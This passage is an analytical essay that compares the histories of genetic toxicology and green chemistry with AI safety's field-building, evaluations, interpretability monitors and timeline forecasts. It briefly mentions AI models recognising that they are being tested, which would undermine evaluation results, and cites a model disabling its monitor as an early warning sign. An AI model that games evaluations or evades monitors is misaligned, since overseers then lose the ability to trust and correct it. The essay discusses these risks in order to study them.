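Genetic toxicology drifted without anyone deciding that it should. Ames changed his mind in public and gave his reasons, which others could then dispute.

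After Ames introduced his test, scientists tried it on many substances and sent him the results. They found mutagens in coffee, tomatoes and broccoli. By the 1980s Ames was telling television audiences that plants make toxic chemicals to defend themselves against insects, and that people probably eat 10,000 times more of these natural pesticides than of synthetic ones. So many chemicals were causing cancer in rodents that he thought it "crazy" to try to eliminate them all. He still wanted to protect workers who breathed in large amounts of them. But he equated the risk of breathing Los Angeles smog for a year with that of smoking for one day, and argued that a society that tried to eliminate every small risk would neglect the big ones.

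Companies were delighted with Ames's list of natural carcinogens. According to Distillations, an executive of the chemical manufacturers' association quoted it in a speech, and a Philip Morris employee asked in a confidential memo whether the company could get Ames on its side. Ames said he took no money from industry because he would have lost his credibility by taking it.

An opponent in one television report said Ames was treating the dangers of smoking as a reason to ignore anything less dangerous. Angela Creager, a historian of science at Princeton, objects on scientific grounds that people have eaten plants throughout their evolution and have ways of repairing the damage they cause, whereas many synthetic substances are new to the body and do not break down easily. Arlene Blum, who had tested Tris with Ames, thinks politics influenced him. She recalls that some environmentalists misrepresented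 his work, while a libertarian in the laboratory introduced him to the free-market economist Milton Friedman. Ames remembered always being sceptical of the left.

Ames's figures are a good case against spending heavily to remove the last traces of every synthetic carcinogen. They do not show that any particular chemical is safe, because they compare quantities and not potency. Tris, for example, was unacceptable in children's pyjamas regardless of how it compared with the chemicals in broccoli. Creager's objection is strongest for chemicals that build up in the body, but weaker as a general rule, since Europeans have eaten tomatoes and potatoes for only a few centuries. Blum may be right about Friedman's influence, but that would not make the argument about dose wrong.

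In the debates that Distillations recounts, both sides were arguing about cancer, and inherited damage hardly came up.

### Green chemistry and its funders

Funders used the term "green chemistry" to mean different things. Maxim's clearest example is France. In the early 2000s, the national institute for agricultural research used it to mean chemistry based on crops. The first French reference book with the term in its title, published in 2005, was about how best to use renewable carbon and did not mention the twelve principles or the American founders. A year later, the national research centre, CNRS, started a programme that used a wider definition and brought in about 900 researchers.

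One French chemist told Maxim that people used the term green chemistry "at the whim of tenders". Another was willing to count Fischer-Tropsch synthesis, a 1920s process for making liquid fuel, as green if it started from plants. In the United States, where the Pollution Prevention Act had shaped the movement, the original emphasis was on toxic waste. The contrast between the two countries makes it likely that funding caused these differences, though interviews cannot prove it. Maxim concludes that the movement grew without toxicology and lost its main original feature.

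Roberts had been harsher in 2005, concluding that green chemistry as a movement "simply is not working". Researchers were publishing plenty of papers, and executives and professors praised the idea, but few would make the large changes it called for. A 2003 RAND Corporation report based on 25 case studies supported this view. It found benefits but called the development of green chemistry "still in its infancy", and listed at least nine barriers, including cost and a shortage of research money. It also noted that scientists knew little about the hazards of some of the new methods. At a 2005 conference, one participant said she was tired of success stories and wanted to discuss why so few people took the field seriously.

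Some supporters told Roberts that green chemistry would have failed if people were still talking about it as a separate field in twenty years. Those twenty years have passed, and the field still has its own institute, journals and annual conference. But this is a poor test, since a specialised conference can continue long after its ideas have spread.

In light of later evidence, Roberts's verdict looks too severe on waste but has held up well on toxicity. Drug companies now routinely compare how much material their processes use, and Maxim found that most universities were favourable or indifferent to green chemistry and rarely hostile. But most of the chemists Maxim interviewed in 2013 and 2014 left toxicity to others.

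American leaders have noticed the gap, and since 2014 some have published appeals for chemists to return to designing safer molecules. They also defend the definition. Julie Zimmerman, a Yale engineer who co-wrote some of these appeals with Anastas, told Congress that "sustainable chemistry" must be based on green chemistry to be more than a marketing phrase. Supporters of sustainable chemistry, who are strongest in German-speaking countries, reply that a green process is not necessarily sustainable. Agreeing on a definition would not establish whether chemists are making fewer toxic substances.

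### What AI safety is supposed to prevent

The geneticists could judge their field against Crow's article. AI safety has no founding document that everyone accepts, so people who complain that the field has drifted from its original purpose disagree about what that purpose was.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) apply the psychological idea of "concept creep" to AI safety. Concept creep is the gradual widening of words for harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression between children, and now covers exclusion from a group of colleagues. Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition, in which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has since spread to new kinds of harm, such as discrimination, damage to democracy and human extinction,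 and to milder harms, such as the anxiety or dependence that a chatbot can cause.

On this account, concern about extinction is a late addition. Many people who built AI safety as a separate field would say instead that they began with catastrophe and others later added discrimination and emotional wellbeing. Both accounts are defensible, because engineers were working on safety long before anyone used the phrase "AI safety", but the organisations and donors behind the newer field mostly came together over catastrophic risk.

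Fearnley and Habli do not say whether widening the definition of safety is good or bad overall. One benefit is that developers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, now have to state which harms it covers. A drawback is that people in the field quarrel over the definition. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A definition that wide does not help funders decide what to pay for first.

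Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour a broad definition of AI safety, distinguish what researchers say the term means from what they treat as AI safety in practice. They use this distinction to criticise researchers for being too narrow, but it is just as useful for detecting the opposite fault, since an organisation can keep the word "catastrophe" in its mission statement while its staff work on something else.

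Governments also change what "safety" means. In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute counted bias and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias. Maxim found something similar in chemistry, where definitions followed policy.

Another complaint is that companies call ordinary product work safety. Dan Hendrycks and several colleagues examined this in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing". They combined each model's scores on tests of general ability into a single number, then checked how closely that number correlated with scores on safety tests across many models. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness. A company could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. The improvement may be real, since a more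 truthful model is better for users, but it is not evidence that anyone did extra work to prevent harm. The paper did not examine budgets, so it does not show how much product work companies have relabelled as safety.

A recent decision at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to classify a change of aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team would put less effort into explaining models completely and more into safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Tools that do this are already the basis of monitors that Anthropic uses on its products, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

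The geneticists moved from finding hazards to studying mechanisms, and this team is moving in the opposite direction. If its purpose was always to make AI safer, the decision brings the work closer to that purpose. It also weakens the suspicion that the team would pursue a full explanation even if the results were disappointing. The 18-month deadline is a risk because work that has to be useful that soon will tend to address problems Anthropic already has. If a monitor translates a model's activity into plausible but wrong text, the error could be hard to detect without the deeper understanding the team has put aside. Because the team published its reasons, outsiders can check in mid-2028 whether the tools became reliable.

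### Checks a field can run on itself

Founders can start by writing down what harm they want to prevent, who would suffer it and what would count as success. Crow's four requests were short, and Frickel could still use them 36 years later. A field may revise its list, but it should record the evidence for the change. Ames and the interpretability team both gave reasons for their changes. The geneticists as a group never announced that inherited damage had become less important, so nobody had to defend the decision.

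The next step is to measure the harm itself. Genetic toxicologists counted tests, chemicals and papers, but the number that mattered was how many new mutations children inherit. They can now track this over time, adjusting for the parents' ages. Green chemists could record how often a replacement substance has passed toxicity tests. AI developers could publish how many serious unauthorised actions their models take per million tasks, and outsiders could check the count. Catastrophes are harder to measure because researchers can't wait for several to happen. They have to choose an earlier sign, such as a model disabling its monitor, and state in advance how often it would have to occur to be alarming.

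A field can also measure what share of its effort goes to preventing the original harm. Outsiders should classify a sample of its papers, grants and jobs, using rules fixed beforehand. For example, research on controlling systems that work against their developers made up only 0.4% of the AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. This low figure gives funders a reason to ask whether the research is neglected, though it does not prove that it is.

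If the share is falling, the reason matters more than the number. Researchers may have shown that the harm is small, in which case they should move on. They may have found the work too difficult with current methods, in which case it makes sense to keep a small group working until better ones are available. The mutagen society still has members who study germ cells, and they are well placed to use the new sequencing methods. If the work stopped only because funders preferred something else, the harm is as uncertain as before, and researchers should say so when they ask for money.

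## Judging how far the comparison holds

Advice drawn from the geneticists and the green chemists depends on a comparison supported by little evidence. There are only two movements to learn from, both mostly American, and both survived. Other groups may have founded a neutral society, kept dues low and run short courses, then disappeared before any sociologist studied them. If many did, these practices have little to do with survival, and studying two survivors would not show that.

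The two cases are also less independent than they look. Both movements drew on American concern about pollution and dealt with the same agency, the EPA. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel wondered whether scientific movements come in waves, as protests do, with early ones creating openings for later ones. He thought new social sciences had clustered in the 1930s and again in the 1970s, but he had no systematic data. If environmental science also had a wave, both movements owed part of their success to when they started, which a field-builder cannot copy.

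Scholars know the geneticists' campaign mainly through Frickel's book, whose abstract calls it the first historical and sociological account of how the field formed. Frickel then helped write the theory that others use to interpret the story, so anything he overlooked in the archives is probably missing from the theory too. Green chemistry has had more observers, and they disagree with one another, which makes their shared findings more believable. Frickel cautioned that case studies do not yield general rules.

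### What happened in other fields

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Muehlhauser went on to study other young fields. He chose them partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016 and partly because good histories of them existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly. The obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, had often worked. But the fields differed greatly in who funded them and in how much of their growth came from efforts within the field rather than outside events.

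Two of his fields hardly grew. One was cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures once medicine can do no more for them, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. The other was molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Congress wrote into law in 2003, largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

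Advocates of both ideas courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed the scientists in neighbouring fields. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living things, fought back. According to a history by a cryonicist, they changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out, threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, and called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue.

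Muehlhauser is very unsure whether these quarrels made much difference. The fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful, and the account of the cryobiologists' behaviour comes from the cryonics side. AI safety ran a similar risk while its early members stayed away from machine-learning conferences. It has still grown quickly, probably because ChatGPT and its successors made its subject hard to dismiss, whereas cryonics has had no comparable success, such as reviving a patient.

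Bioethics is a more encouraging case of a field that outsiders built. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but they neglected the subject. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject full-time, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other early funders. When courts and government commissions needed advice, these people were the available experts. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course.

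In Europe, medical societies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. New treatments raised much the same moral problems on both continents, so Baker, the historian whom Muehlhauser follows, attributes the difference to American doctors' neglect of the subject. This is the kind of comparison between countries that Frickel wanted. It suggests that outsiders can take over a subject when the profession neglects it and somebody in authority needs answers. Machine-learning researchers neglected safety for years, but outsiders' chance to take over is shrinking now that universities and frontier labs employ their own safety specialists.

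### The ten-field study

Snodin and a colleague, Megan Kinniment, tried to be more systematic. They examined ten academic fields that aim to develop a technology, including AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and lab-grown meat. For each year, usually from 1920 to 2020, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as an early prototype, a prestigious advocate, or funders willing to accept failure. They also judged when each field became self-sustaining, meaning it could attract money and people without relying on one small group.

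Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. The median for these eight is 18 years. The other two were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. Including them raises the median to 22.5 years, whether or not they ever become self-sustaining, because both had already passed 26 years.

All eight successful fields had a prototype by the year they became self-sustaining, and none faced serious opposition from mainstream scientists at that point. The other two fields had no prototype and did face such opposition. Money alone does not explain the difference, since those two had received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more. Most of the successful fields had no prestigious advocate, which fits poorly with Frickel and Gross's proposition about eminent critics. But new technologies do not always challenge a discipline's habits, and eminent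 support may matter more to movements that do.

Snodin warns that the choice of fields could have produced the result about opposition. He and Kinniment probably knew of the two unsuccessful fields through effective altruist and futurist circles, which may favour ambitious ideas that other scientists reject. The two fields are a programme for reversing the damage of ageing and atomically precise manufacturing. The second is essentially Drexler's nanotechnology under another name, so Snodin's study and Muehlhauser's partly count the same failure twice.

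The data are also rough. One person usually spent 10 to 20 hours researching each field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches. The same person recorded the factors and chose the year of success, so they may have favoured a year in which several factors changed together.

Fields that prevent harm may follow a different timetable. They have no prototype to show, unless a cheap test counts as one, and their starting date depends on which event is treated as the beginning. Genetic toxicology took 26 years if counted from Lederberg's letter to Muller until the Act of 1976, but only seven if counted from the founding of the EMS. The study supports the modest claim that new fields usually need more than ten years and that conflict with neighbouring fields is a bad sign.

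### How the hazards differ

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, finds no single case that fits AI, so it compares nuclear secrecy, research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) and the lie detector. These cases are useful because one of them is sometimes a closer match where AI differs most from chemicals.

The geneticists worried about chemicals that were already in food and medicines. Much of AI safety concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so evaluators have to infer their behaviour from weaker models. The lessons of the Ames test therefore apply less well to AI, because validating a test requires known cases of the harm. Goldstein's 1960 approach also applies less well, because it began by counting how many people a chemical reached.

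Without the systems themselves, people rely on estimates, which differ greatly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, so the disagreement is larger than the gap between the two figures.

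A defender of the comparison can reply that inherited damage was also unseen, uncertain and long-term, yet biologists feared a threat that the abstract of Frickel's book describes as "possibly global". This similarity supports the lessons about arguing under uncertainty, such as asking for research before claiming proof. It supports the lessons about testing less, because a geneticist could at least obtain the suspect chemical.

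Anyone who uses this defence should also accept that later studies of families found no sign of the genetic emergency Crow feared. The geneticists were right to demand tests, but that did not make their worst fear correct, and the same could turn out to be true of AI safety.

An AI model can sometimes recognise a test, which a chemical cannot, so a good result from a model deserves less trust. The lie detector is a closer comparison because the person being tested may want to beat it. In 1983 a congressional research office found only limited evidence that lie detectors work. American courts mostly kept the results out of trials, yet employers outside the federal government were using more than a million tests a year to screen job applicants. An unreliable test can spread wherever nobody has to defend it against an opponent. A company's private evaluation of its own model is in much the same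 position, and an outside critic with access could challenge it as an opposing lawyer would.

Unlike mutagens, AI can also help carry out research. It might speed up both safety work and the development of the next model, but the histories of genetic toxicology and green chemistry don't show which it would speed up more.

Any laboratory could buy caffeine, but only a few companies hold the most capable AI models, so the lesson of the information centre at Oak Ridge applies less well to AI. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the faster progress, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI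 in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted part of the report. Outsiders therefore cannot check an important step in the argument.

Concentration does make regulation easier in one respect. The EPA had some 60,000 chemicals to consider, while an AI regulator could start with a handful of companies.

AI safety also differs in where its people and money came from. Genetic toxicology came out of genetics and radiation biology, as Allen notes, and its founders were already respected there. AI safety's early members and donors came largely from outside machine learning, which weakens the lesson that a society can recruit through its founders' reputations. Crow could ask a sceptical colleague to join as a fellow geneticist, but a philosopher with a donor's money could not approach a machine-learning professor that way. AI safety has since gained eminent insiders such as Bengio and Hinton, so this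 difference matters less than it did ten years ago.

### How much time there is

A chemical that damaged genes in 1969 still damaged them in 1976, when Congress passed a law about such chemicals. AI models, however, change within months, so an evaluation that takes ten years to validate may apply only to systems that nobody uses anymore. How serious this problem is depends on how soon much more capable AI arrives, and forecasters disagree by decades.

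In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave the AI Futures Project's 10 November forecasts, which assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May that included superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events.

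| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
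| Superforecasters in the same survey | The same | Median 2047 |

The surveyed experts' dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Their milestone also requires the AI to be on sale and to cost at most five times as much as human labour. But it requires less skill than beating top experts at almost everything, so differences in definition cannot explain most of the gap of more than twenty years.

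Forecasters who expect slower AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. In a large survey in December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type mathematical problem until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey also closed six months before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

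The fast forecasts are also open to doubt. They rest mostly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Under their most aggressive model at the time, the acceleration they inferred three months later had less than a 4% chance of happening. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) adds that members of the group had moved their dates later during 2025. Since the forecasts shifted this much in response to one report, another report could reverse the change.

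Sceptics also doubt that faster research will have the effects the group expects. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating every well-defined task still leaves people with the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He says companies where AI writes nearly all the code have found that they still need software engineers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete and compares them with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Todd also accepts that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

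The forecasting record is a good reason to distrust the late dates, but the forecasts of fast progress are too unstable to plan around alone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case AI takes longer. This seems the right test for anything AI safety borrows from the chemical movements.

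If the fast forecasts are right, the benefits of new degrees, endowed professorships and ten-year validation studies would mostly come too late. Short courses and blind tests of an evaluation would still be useful, since a small team can organise them in months. The geneticists voted to found their society about four months after the meeting where they decided to have one. People have also been organising around AI risk for about two decades, already longer than the median in Snodin's study.

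Rules can also come quickly. Biologists working on recombinant DNA first called for a voluntary pause, then proposed safety measures at a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. By June 1976, the National Institutes of Health had turned these into guidelines for the researchers it funded. Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought the guidelines too weak. A local board met twice a week through the autumn, and in February 1977 the city passed stricter rules that included laboratory inspections.

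The biologists had largely agreed to stop while they worked out the risks, and one agency paid for much of the research. No funder has that much influence over frontier AI labs, so pressure would have to come from governments. Historians of this episode also say that self-regulation by scientists has never been enough, and the behaviour of the Cambridge residents supports this claim.

### How to borrow a lesson

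Steven Teles, who wrote a history of the conservative legal movement in America, thought the worst mistake its imitators could make was to build "carbon copies" of its organisations, because the successful ones had addressed particular weaknesses at a particular time. Open Philanthropy quotes this warning at length, and it also applies to anyone who wants to found an EMS for AI.

A safer way to borrow from another field is to name the mechanism that made something work there, list the conditions it needed, and check whether each one holds in AI. The last step is to look for a case in which somebody relied on the same mechanism and it failed.

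When a success has an attractive explanation, it is easy to overlook the conditions that helped produce it. Free-market economists, for example, cultivated academics and journalists for decades before their ideas became dominant around 1980. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for their success may have been that the ideas favoured large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them, although the economists' admirers credit their patience. AI safety advocates often ask companies to spend more and go slower, so patience would probably achieve less for them.

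Hollaender's decision to bring chemical companies into the EMS illustrates the procedure. He expected early involvement to soften the companies' resistance to regulation. If it did, three conditions helped: the society had many small corporate donors, companies could save money by finding a bad chemical early, and scientists could test chemicals without the companies' cooperation. The first and third conditions are missing in AI, because frontier labs are few and control access to their models. The second holds only in part, because a bad evaluation result may save a company from a scandal but also delay a profitable launch.

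The conservative legal movement shows how depending on business can undermine a movement. Its first public-interest law firms had close ties to local businessmen, who abandoned their free-market principles whenever government favours suited them. A critical report in 1980 urged the movement to depend less on business. Donors gradually moved their money, and a later generation of firms did much better in the Supreme Court. People who run AI evaluation groups would recognise the report's complaint, though law firms are very different from toxicology laboratories. Hollaender's lesson therefore applies only in a narrower form, in which an evaluator should seek the labs' cooperation and information but get its money from somewhere else.

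People tend to skip the search for failures because it is the hardest step. Few people write histories of failed campaigns, so someone borrowing lessons from another field may have to ask older researchers what happened to groups that never founded a journal. It is a bad sign if every lesson they borrow supports what they were already doing.
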